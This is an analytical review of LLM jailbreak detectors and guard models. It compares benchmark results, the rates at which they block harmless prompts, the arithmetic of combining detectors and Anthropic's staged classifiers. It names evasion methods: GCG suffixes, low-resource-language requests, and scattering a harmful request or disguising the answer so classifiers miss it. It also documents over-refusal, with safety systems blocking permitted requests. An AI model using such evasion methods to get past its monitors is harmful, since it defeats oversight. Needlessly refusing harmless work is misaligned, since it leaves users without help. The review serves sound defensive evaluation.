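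The monitor caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN ones without training on any attacks. It wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, while the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreak prompts and wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of harmless ones. Because the monitor starts from a harmful answer, it is better suited to alerting staff to a new kind of attack than to stopping the first person who uses it.

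## How many harmless prompts each detector blocks

The share of harmless prompts a detector blocks depends heavily on which prompts the testers choose. Most detectors let through nearly all everyday requests, few of which contain anything alarming. Detectors more often block harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing time at an airport. Researchers call the blocking of harmless requests over-refusal and have built test sets to measure it.

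### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Each is a single English question that is clearly safe but shares vocabulary with unsafe requests. Some use a word with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others concern violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, a painful historical event, or the private details of a fictional character, such as James Bond's social security number.

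The test set also includes 200 unsafe prompts, written by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. A detector that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one of the two wrong. The unsafe prompts are needed because a system that never refuses would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

Röttger and colleagues tested chat models, not detectors, and read every answer themselves. Llama-2-70B-Chat with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on violent-sounding questions in a safe context, such as a game or a film, fully refusing 24 of the 25. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% of the safe prompts. GPT-4 fully refused 16 prompts, 13 of them about fictional characters' private details. Röttger and colleagues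 blame "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models are too sensitive to particular words.

GradSafe wrongly blocked 32 harmless prompts in XSTest, Llama Guard 38 and OpenAI's moderation service 12, judging by the precision and recall that Xie and colleagues reported. When they asked Llama-2 whether each prompt was safe, it flagged 191 of the safe ones. ARBITER, a much later guard model from Islam and colleagues, blocked 12.

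OR-Bench is far larger than XSTest, with 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are labelled harmless. Testers usually draw a sample, as Wang and colleagues did when they took 1,000 prompts at random. A sample of that size gives a finer measurement, because each blocked prompt adds 0.1 percentage points to the block rate, compared with 0.4 on XSTest. But probably nobody checked 80,000 labels as closely as Röttger and colleagues checked XSTest's 250, so a detector may be right to block some of the prompts.

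Researchers made ordinary test sets, such as AlpacaEval, for purposes other than testing jailbreak detectors, and few of their prompts sound dangerous. GSM8K contains math word problems and HumanEval contains programming tasks, so these two also test whether a detector wrongly blocks prompts with numbers or code.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) proposes a defence that works while the model is writing its answer. It reports results on seven sets of ordinary prompts separately from those on XSTest, which is sensible because a combined average mostly depends on how many prompts of each kind the testers included. The defence refused almost none of the ordinary prompts, while a rival method that retrains the model often refused more than a tenth of harmless prompts.

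### Results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Zhang and colleagues ran their detectors on 150 GSM8K problems, all 164 HumanEval tasks, 805 AlpacaEval instructions and 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each detector blocked. For guard models that can also check answers, it again uses the version that checks only the prompt:

| Detector | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | OR-Bench | Average |
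|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| GradSafe | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Prompt Guard | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama Guard | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| WildGuard | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| SelfGrader | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| SelfDefend, asking about intent | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| SelfDefend, asking for the harmful part | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 21.0 | 6.5 |
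| Gradient Cuff | 15.3 | 51.2 | 24.1 | 10.0 | 25.2 |
| Token Highlighter | 99.3 | 100 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| QGuard | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average gives each set equal weight, so 150 maths problems count as much as 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. If every prompt counted equally, Gradient Cuff's rate would fall from 25.2% to about 19%, and the rate for the worse version of SelfDefend would rise from 6.5% to about 11%. Real traffic has its own mix of prompts, so neither average predicts the share of harmless prompts a detector would block in a live service.

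The perplexity filter blocked five AlpacaEval instructions and nothing else. OR-Bench prompts put alarming words into ordinary sentences, so their perplexity is normal. The filter also let all the programming tasks through, which is more surprising because code caused trouble for Alon and Kamfonas. They scored prompts with GPT-2, while this filter used Llama-2-7B, which is probably better at predicting code. The threshold matters too. Jain and colleagues also took theirs from a collection of harmful requests, but their filter blocked 6.3% of AlpacaEval, ten times as much as this one.

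GradSafe blocked no maths or programming prompts and made nearly all its mistakes on OR-Bench. This fits the idea that its score reflects conflict with the model's safety training. A model has no reason to refuse a maths problem, but it may have learned to refuse some harmless requests that sound dangerous, and GradSafe would then block them too. Using Llama-2-7B-Chat, GradSafe blocked 13% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The larger Llama-2 model fully refused a similar share, 14%, without a system prompt, though the figures come from different models and could be close by chance.

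Gradient Cuff showed the opposite pattern, blocking half of HumanEval and a quarter of AlpacaEval but only a tenth of OR-Bench, so alarming words can't be the main cause. Zhang and colleagues attribute the mistakes to an unstable filtering process. Gradient Cuff may have blocked so much of HumanEval because the tasks are unfinished pieces of code. Hu, Chen and Ho set the threshold using chatbot instructions, so it may not suit this kind of text. A small shift in the embeddings might also make the model reply with an apology for not understanding the code, which the keyword test would count as a refusal.

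Code alone doesn't explain this, because Gradient Cuff blocked none of the HumanEval tasks when it protected Vicuna-13B. One other detector, SelfGrader, blocked 77% of the tasks when it used only the malice rating.

The semantic detectors almost never blocked maths or code. Their mistakes were on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts mention harmful subjects. SelfDefend blocked 21% of these prompts when it asked the model which part broke the rules, but 8.8% when it asked what the user intended. To judge intent, the model has to consider the whole sentence rather than just pick out an alarming phrase. Wang and colleagues measured a block rate of 22.1% for the first version and also suspect that it gives too little weight to context.

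Guard models blocked fewer harmless prompts when they were given the model's answer along with the prompt. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts blocked fell from 5.4% to 1.0% for Llama Guard and from 9.6% to 2.2% for GuardReasoner. If a question sounds dangerous but the answer is about removing weeds, the answer is much better evidence that the question was harmless than the question alone.

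### Figures that don't add up

Some entries in Zhang and colleagues' results are doubtful. SelfDefend's rate on GSM8K is 0.06% before rounding. A single run on 150 problems can't produce that rate, because blocking just one problem would give 0.67%. The figure is probably a misprint for 0.66%, which they report for the same detector with Vicuna.

WildGuard's 3.1% on OR-Bench is a more serious problem because it is probably too low. This version of WildGuard reads only the prompt, so its rate shouldn't depend on which model it protects, yet Zhang and colleagues report 11.7% with both Qwen models. Llama Guard and Prompt Guard each had the same OR-Bench rate with all four protected models, as expected. Wang and colleagues also found a rate above 10% for WildGuard. The true figure is therefore probably near 11.7%, which would raise WildGuard's average to about 3.6% and put it behind GuardReasoner.

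Token Highlighter's 99% is hard to interpret because the method alters prompts instead of blocking them, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain what they counted as a block. They might have counted cases where the model refused the altered prompt, or cases where the alteration spoiled the answer.

Neither reading fits the other evidence well. In Hu, Chen and Ho's test, Llama-2's win rate on AlpacaEval barely fell, which would be impossible if the model had refused nearly every instruction. Zhang and colleagues report that, with Vicuna, the defence let through 88% of attack prompts but blocked 99% of harmless ones, much the same implausible pattern as with Qwen3.5.

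The reported rates are also odd. For HumanEval with Qwen3.5, the rate is 99.96%, which no single run could produce because each of the 164 tasks counts for 0.61 percentage points. An average over at least 14 runs could produce it, but Zhang and colleagues used four runs in their main attack experiments. Token Highlighter may well cause many refusals at strong settings, but the 99% figure shouldn't count as a measurement of how many.

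### The same detectors in other tests

*HE-Guardrail* provides a check on two of these results. It tested GradSafe and Llama Guard with the same protected model and the same two sources of everyday and dangerous-sounding prompts, although the detectors ran on encrypted text:

| Detector | AlpacaEval: Zhang | AlpacaEval: *HE-Guardrail* | OR-Bench: Zhang | OR-Bench: *HE-Guardrail* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
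| GradSafe | 0.5% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 0.4% | 1.4% | 5.4% | 2.2% |

The Llama Guard results differ because the papers used different versions. *HE-Guardrail* used Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion parameters, while Wang and colleagues used the original, and Zhang and colleagues followed their setup. Llama Guard 3 blocked fewer dangerous-sounding prompts than the original but more everyday ones, 11 of 805 instead of three. It also let fewer attacks through, an average of 39% over six attack sets compared with 70% for the original.

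GradSafe blocked 32 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts in one test and two in the other, a gap far too large to come from random sampling. Both tests gave almost the same pass rates on attacks, including 77% and 78% for GCG, so the detectors can't have been very different. Encryption probably didn't cause the gap, since the encrypted detectors gave the same verdict as ordinary versions in 99.7% of cases. Neither paper explains the difference, so it seems safest to treat GradSafe's block rate on OR-Bench as somewhere between 0.2% and 3%.

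A detector that blocks few harmless prompts on OR-Bench may still block many in use. Sheta and Masoudi adapted GradSafe to conversations, and their version blocked most real ones at the threshold that had worked best on artificial ones.

The result can also depend on what testers count as a refusal. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts every harmless prompt that gets no answer, whether the detector blocked it or the protected model refused it. With an eight-billion-parameter guard model, 26 of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered, as did 35% of 400 OR-Bench prompts. The undefended model refused eight of the 100 prompts in the first set, so the guard must have blocked between 18 and 26 of them, depending on how many of those eight it also blocked.

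For users, it is right to count the model's own refusals together with the detector's blocks, because they get no answer either way. Judging a detector, though, requires knowing how many refusals it adds. If Gradient Cuff blocks a question that the model would always have refused, the user is no worse off. A test should ideally report the undefended model's refusals, the detector's blocks and the total.

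Even at its lowest plausible value, 18%, this guard's rate is much higher than any rate Zhang and colleagues report for guard models that check prompts. The harmless prompts were different, and the guard may have been too. *TRACE* found large differences even between versions of Llama Guard. Llama Guard 2 mostly erred by blocking safe content, while Llama Guard 1, 3 and 4 mostly erred by missing unsafe content, as did WildGuard.

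Changing one component can have a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues used SelfDefend's model as the grader in SelfGrader, with Vicuna as the protected model, the average benign refusal rate rose from 0.5% to 47%, and the system blocked 96% of the programming tasks. With GuardReasoner as the grader, the refusal rate rose to 5.3%, but the pass rate fell.

Results on real harmless traffic are rarer and more useful than benchmark results. *PGuard* (2026), which presents guard models for systems that handle text and images, reports both. On the XSTest and OR-Bench benchmarks, one version of PGuard blocked an average of 6.1% of harmless prompts, and the others blocked 13.6% to 15.4%. Of two other guards, NExT-Guard blocked 17.4% and SIREN blocked 22.4%.

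PGuard's versions wrongly blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of real text prompts, less than both versions of Qwen3Guard in the same test. They blocked at most 0.6% of real prompts that included images or other media. The deliberately difficult sets overstated the problem for most versions, but wrongly blocking one real text prompt in every 20 to 27 is still a high error rate.

### Blocking everything, or almost nothing

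QGuard blocked every attack, but it also blocked all 2,119 harmless prompts. It has a model answer a series of hand-written yes-or-no safety questions about each prompt, which Zhang and colleagues think makes it too cautious. In *Safe responses matter* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, QGuard also rejected every request, harmful or safe.

Its F1 score in that study was nevertheless 0.667, higher than the 0.651 of HiddenDetector, which blocked 75% of safe requests and missed 15% of harmful ones. Both scores are poor. Any detector that blocks every prompt scores 0.667 when half the test prompts are harmful.

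The study also reports an area of 0.75 under QGuard's precision-recall curve, where random scores would give about 0.5. This is probably because QGuard gave every prompt the same verdict, which leaves only one real point on the curve. A straight line from that point to a precision of 1 at zero recall encloses an area of exactly 0.75. Summary scores can therefore make a useless detector look better than random, whereas the benign refusal rate of 100% shows that QGuard blocked every harmless prompt.

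The perplexity filter, by contrast, blocked only 0.2% of harmless prompts, the lowest rate in the table, but it also stopped only 38 of the 2,215 attack prompts. Any detector that blocks almost nothing will have a low rate on harmless prompts, so this figure alone doesn't show that the filter works well.

JBShield looks for signs of harmful and jailbreak content in the protected model's internal activity. In *HE-Guardrail*, it blocked one of 1,805 harmless prompts. But it let through an average of 77% of attacks, and on all six attack sets the attack success rate was the same as with no detector. *HE-Guardrail* attributes the low rates at which JBShield and GradSafe block harmless prompts to permissive rules, not to better detection.

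To compare detectors fairly, testers need to set the thresholds so that every detector blocks the same share of the same harmless prompts, then count how many attacks each one catches. Karne did this, but it is harder with a detector such as SelfDefend, which gives its verdict in words and has no threshold to adjust. In that case, testers can adjust the other detectors to block the same share of harmless prompts as it does.

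Zhang and colleagues used fixed thresholds, but a few of their results can be compared because the detectors blocked similar shares of harmless prompts. SelfGrader blocked 3.8% of OR-Bench when it averaged over the ten most likely numbers instead of 20, while GradSafe blocked 3.2% and Prompt Guard 2.5%. At those settings, GradSafe was clearly the worst of the three at catching human-written jailbreak prompts, letting through 61%, compared with 8.5% for SelfGrader and none for Prompt Guard. The ranking could be different for other attacks, since Prompt Guard let every Bengali request through.

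### How many blocks are correct

Attacks make up about half of the prompts in many tests but only a tiny share of ordinary traffic. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless prompts. It blocks 900 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, so only about 8% of its blocks are correct. The general formula, with the two rates written as fractions, is:

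share of blocks that are correct = detection rate × attacks / (detection rate × attacks + benign refusal rate × harmless prompts)

The next table keeps the detection rate at 90% and changes only the benign refusal rate:

| Benign refusal rate | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
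| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

Catching all 1,000 attacks instead of 90% of them would raise the share of correct blocks only from 8% to 9% if the detector still blocked 1% of harmless prompts. If it caught 90% of attacks but blocked 3.7% of harmless prompts, PGuard's lowest average rate on real text, the share would be about 2%.

In a balanced test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, the same detector would block 900 attacks and ten harmless prompts, so 99% of its blocks would be correct. Precision and F1 scores from a test therefore don't apply to a service unless the share of attacks is similar. Detection and benign refusal rates don't depend on that share, so they are more useful to report, although they still depend on which prompts the testers choose.

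A low share of correct blocks may be acceptable if a missed attack could do great harm and a wrongly blocked user can easily rephrase the question. It is a bigger problem if the service suspends accounts or sends every blocked prompt to a person for review. Reviewers would read about 11 harmless prompts for every attack at a benign refusal rate of 1%, and about one at 0.1%.

Wrong blocks also add up for each user. If they occurred at random, someone who sent 100 harmless prompts would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong block at a benign refusal rate of 1%, and a 10% chance at 0.1%. In practice, wrong blocks are concentrated on certain subjects, so most people might never notice the detector, while a nurse who asks about overdoses or a historian who asks about massacres is blocked repeatedly.

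Measuring such low rates takes a lot of harmless prompts. A detector with a true rate of 0.1% would block about one prompt in a sample of 1,000, but that result would also be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 0.56%. Ten blocks in 10,000 would narrow the range to 0.05–0.18%. Zhang and colleagues' 150 maths problems are much too few, because even a detector that blocked 2% of such problems would have about a 5% chance of blocking none of them.

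## What combining detectors can and cannot fix

A perplexity filter catches some gibberish suffixes and a guard model catches many plainly worded requests, so a service might get better protection by running both. The benefit depends on how the service combines their outputs and how often both miss the same attacks.

If any detector may block a prompt, an attack has to get past all of them, so adding a detector can only raise the detection rate. It can also only raise the benign refusal rate, because each detector adds its own mistakes. If the service blocks a prompt only when several detectors agree, it blocks fewer harmless prompts but misses more attacks. In a cascade, a lightweight detector examines every prompt and sends the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive detector, which makes the final decision. This saves a lot of computation, but the second detector never receives the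 attacks that the first one misses.

### Working out the limits

When any detector may block, the share of prompts that the combination blocks has simple limits:

lowest possible share = the highest share that any one detector blocks

highest possible share = the sum of the detectors' shares, up to 100%

The same limits apply to attacks and to harmless prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a perplexity filter blocked 38 of 100 GCG prompts, GradSafe blocked 22 and Llama Guard blocked 62. If the filter and GradSafe blocked only prompts that Llama Guard also blocked, 38 prompts would still get through all three. If the three overlapped as little as possible, together they would block all 100, since their totals add up to 122.

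The totals don't show which prompts each detector blocked, so the combined pass rate could be anywhere from 0% to 38%. If the misses were independent, it would be 0.62 × 0.78 × 0.38, or about 18%. Independence is plausible for the filter and Llama Guard, because the filter reacts to the suffix and Llama Guard mostly to the request, but this is only a guess.

Of the 315 Bengali requests, the filter blocked none, GradSafe blocked 26 and Llama Guard blocked 15. Even if GradSafe and Llama Guard blocked entirely different requests, combining the three detectors' verdicts would block only 41. The other 274 (87%) would still get through because all three detectors missed them.

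The three detectors blocked five, four and three of the 805 harmless AlpacaEval instructions, so together they would block between five and 12. They would also block between 54 and 86 of the 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts. None blocked any maths or programming prompts. Averaged over the four sets, the combined benign refusal rate is between 1.5% and 2.5%.

The table compares the possible rules. All figures are percentages:

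| Rule | GCG let through | Bengali let through | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 38 | 95 | 1.4 |
| Any of the three may block | 0–38 | 87–92 | 1.5–2.5 |
| Two of the three must agree | 40–89 | 95–100 | 0–1.0 |
| All three must agree | 78–100 | 100 | 0–0.1 |

Blocking a prompt only when two detectors flag it would catch fewer GCG prompts than using Llama Guard alone, however the misses overlap. Llama Guard caught 62 prompts, but the other two detectors could have flagged at most 60 of them. Requiring two flags makes more sense when the detectors are about equally good and wrongly flag different harmless prompts.

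A fourth detector could help with Bengali if it recognised the requests that the other three miss. SelfGrader let through only 12% of Bengali requests. If it were added and could block prompts on its own, the combined pass rate would be at most 12%, and the benign refusal rate would be between 1.9% and 4.4%. But SelfGrader alone had a benign refusal rate of 1.9% and missed only two GCG prompts, so the other three detectors would add little except false alarms. Gradient Cuff let through 16% of Bengali requests but blocked a quarter of harmless prompts, and any combination that let it block prompts on its own would block at least as many.

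A fair test would compare the combination with a single detector at the same benign refusal rate. Suppose a service accepts blocking 1% of harmless prompts. It can set two detectors to block 0.5% each, so together they block at most 1%. Each will catch fewer attacks than it would at 1%, so the pair is better only if they catch sufficiently different attacks.

### What a cascade saves and what it loses

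A cascade's detection rate and average cost are:

detection rate = share of attacks the first stage flags × share of those the second stage blocks

average cost = cost of first stage + share of prompts flagged × cost of second stage

Suppose the first stage flags 98% of attacks and 10% of harmless prompts. If the second stage blocks 95% of the attacks it receives, the cascade blocks about 93% of all attacks. If the second stage also blocks 1% of the harmless prompts it receives, the cascade blocks only 0.1% of all harmless prompts. In practice, the second stage may block more than 1%, because it receives only the harmless prompts that already looked suspicious.

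The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms, since each one only adds some computation, but it must miss few jailbreaks because no later stage corrects a miss. A perplexity filter raises few false alarms and misses many jailbreaks. If it decided which prompts WildGuard examined on Llama-3, the cascade would miss at least 62% of the GCG prompts and all the human-written ones, while WildGuard alone missed only 2% and 3%.

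Such a cascade would take very little compute, but only because WildGuard would hardly ever run. A lower perplexity threshold would send more prompts to WildGuard. However, fluent jailbreaks have about the same perplexity as ordinary text, so catching them this way would mean sending it much of the ordinary traffic too.

A perplexity filter can still go first if a guard model checks every prompt that the filter doesn't flag. The filter blocks the strangest suffixes, and because either detector can block a prompt, this sequence catches everything that running both on every prompt would catch. It saves very little computation, because the guard model skips only the prompts that the filter blocks, which are a tiny share of ordinary traffic.

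### A second defence for flagged prompts

Jain and colleagues wanted to pass flagged prompts to another defence instead of discarding them, and tested paraphrasing as one candidate. A language model rewrites the prompt before the protected model receives it. The rewrite should preserve an ordinary request but lose the exact tokens that a GCG suffix depends on.

They used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the attacks. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded:

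| Protected model | GCG suffix | GCG suffix, paraphrased | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all the benefit of the suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped only slightly on Alpaca, which answers most harmful requests even without the suffix. The small improvement there came from GPT-3.5 sometimes refusing to paraphrase a harmful request.

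Paraphrasing every prompt lowered the quality of answers to AlpacaEval instructions by about 10% on Vicuna and 15% on Guanaco. Some of the loss probably came from cases where GPT-3.5 answered the instruction instead of rewriting it. Paraphrasing only the prompts flagged by a windowed perplexity filter would make the loss much smaller. On Vicuna, the filter flagged about 15% of these instructions, so the average loss would be about 1.5% if paraphrasing lowered the quality of those answers by the same 10%. The filter also flagged every GCG prompt, so the protection against those should stay the same.

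The second defence makes false alarms less harmful, but it doesn't help with attacks that the filter fails to flag. An attacker may also be able to target the defence directly. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find a prompt that made the paraphraser, Llama-2-7B-Chat, output a chosen ten-token attack string exactly. They expect this to be harder when the attacker doesn't know which model does the paraphrasing.

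### Checking the answer as well

A service can also check both the prompt and the answer, as Chang and colleagues' GuardrailAgent does. If a prompt passes the comparison with known attacks and the protected model doesn't refuse, a second agent compares the model's answer with about 900 answers from earlier jailbreaks.

Chang and colleagues chose three older models with weak safety training, so that the results would mostly reflect the detectors. The table shows the percentage of prompts detected for seven of the ten attacks. Where an attack had to target a particular model, the target was Vicuna-7B. Prompt Guard checks only the prompt, and the other three detectors also check the answer:

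| Prompts | GuardrailAgent | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI moderation | Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 87.5 | 54.0 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
| AIM | 100 | 49.0 | 55.2 | 100 |
| Base64 | 98.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 100 |
| GCG | 80.6 | 76.2 | 46.3 | 60.0 |
| TAP | 82.5 | 55.6 | 38.8 | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 76.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 33.1 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 1.6 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

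GuardrailAgent did best or nearly best on every attack, but it blocked 16 of the 1,000 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 blocked one. If Llama Guard 4's threshold were lowered until it blocked as many harmless prompts as GuardrailAgent, it might catch more attacks, so the comparison probably overstates GuardrailAgent's lead. The harmless prompts were also easy to classify, because ChatGPT was asked to write legal, harmless requests and few of them sound dangerous.

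One false alarm was a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome, which matched a stored "jailbreak" that seems to be just a template for planning an adventure trip. Another was a request for a debugging exercise for interns, which matched a stored prompt about a coding tutor. Some false alarms may therefore come from harmless prompts in the collection of known attacks, and removing those prompts could lower the benign refusal rate without missing many more attacks.

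The check on the answer contributed little. On ChatGLM3-6B, it raised overall detection from 93.1% to 93.9%, and on the other two models by about two percentage points. Many of the remaining prompts may not have drawn a harmful answer, so Chang and colleagues also tested only jailbreaks that had succeeded against ChatGLM3-6B:

| Detector | Missed by the prompt check | Share of those caught by the answer check | Overall detection |
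|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| OpenAI moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |

GuardrailAgent's answer check missed 84% of the harmful answers it received, even though harmful answers should be easier to recognise than disguised prompts. This may be partly because it looks for resemblance to old jailbreak answers instead of judging directly whether an answer is harmful. But Llama Guard 4 does judge harm, and it did no better. AutoDefense, a system of several language models that examines only answers, caught 47.3% of the full set of successful jailbreaks. It might do worse on those that GuardrailAgent's prompt check missed, which could be harder to catch.

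Running both checks is also slow. The prompt check takes 6.8 seconds and the answer check takes 3.6 seconds, and most of that time is spent waiting for calls to an outside model. A query that goes through both costs about $0.009, or $9,000 per million queries. Nearly all harmless prompts go through both, so ordinary users would account for most of the cost.

### Anthropic's staged classifiers

The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers also checked prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's successor to them, reports two kinds of attack that exploited this. One splits a harmful request into fragments scattered through a longer harmless text, so the prompt classifier can miss it. The other makes the model disguise its answer, which then looks harmless without the prompt. Letting either classifier block doesn't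 help if only a detector that reads the prompt and answer together can recognise the harm.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a single classifier that reads the whole exchange while the model is answering. It was harder to beat but needed 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, they put a smaller classifier in front of it. They set the smaller classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests, and it passed about 10% of traffic on to the larger one.

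The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activity. The model has already done most of the work, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On this scale, a positive score means harm is more likely than not. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2, so a strongly positive score from one can outweigh a mildly negative score from the other. If they give 1 and −3, the final score is −0.8. Blocking only when both scores are positive would let both exchanges through, while blocking when either score is positive would stop both exchanges.

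The probe and the classifier also make fairly different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The probe was more likely to flag harmless scientific questions, which is a good reason not to let it refuse prompts by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as serious if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about weapons:

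| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that its final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The final system costs about one-fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier.

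The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have raised the rate to 5.5%, about 110 times as high. Some of the refused traffic may have been real attacks, so the rate for harmless traffic could be slightly lower.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement over that version is about a third. The two-stage system without a probe refused even less, so the probe's main advantage is that it uses less compute.

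The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious attack in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the older system's rate, so luck could explain some of the difference. None of their attacks got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the reward programme had got such answers from the earlier two-stage system either, but expert testers outside it later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

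A low average refusal rate can also hide heavy blocking in one subject. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions to Claude Fable 5, a later and more capable model. The system passed these questions to the less capable Opus 5 instead of refusing them. Jain and colleagues had similarly suggested treating flagged prompts differently. Users usually got an answer, though some reported that their sessions stopped partway through a task.

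Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these switches by about 85% in testing. According to Constantin, Anthropic did this by rewriting the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology. Adding another detector would not have solved the problem, because Anthropic had deliberately written the original rules to cover far more than dangerous requests.
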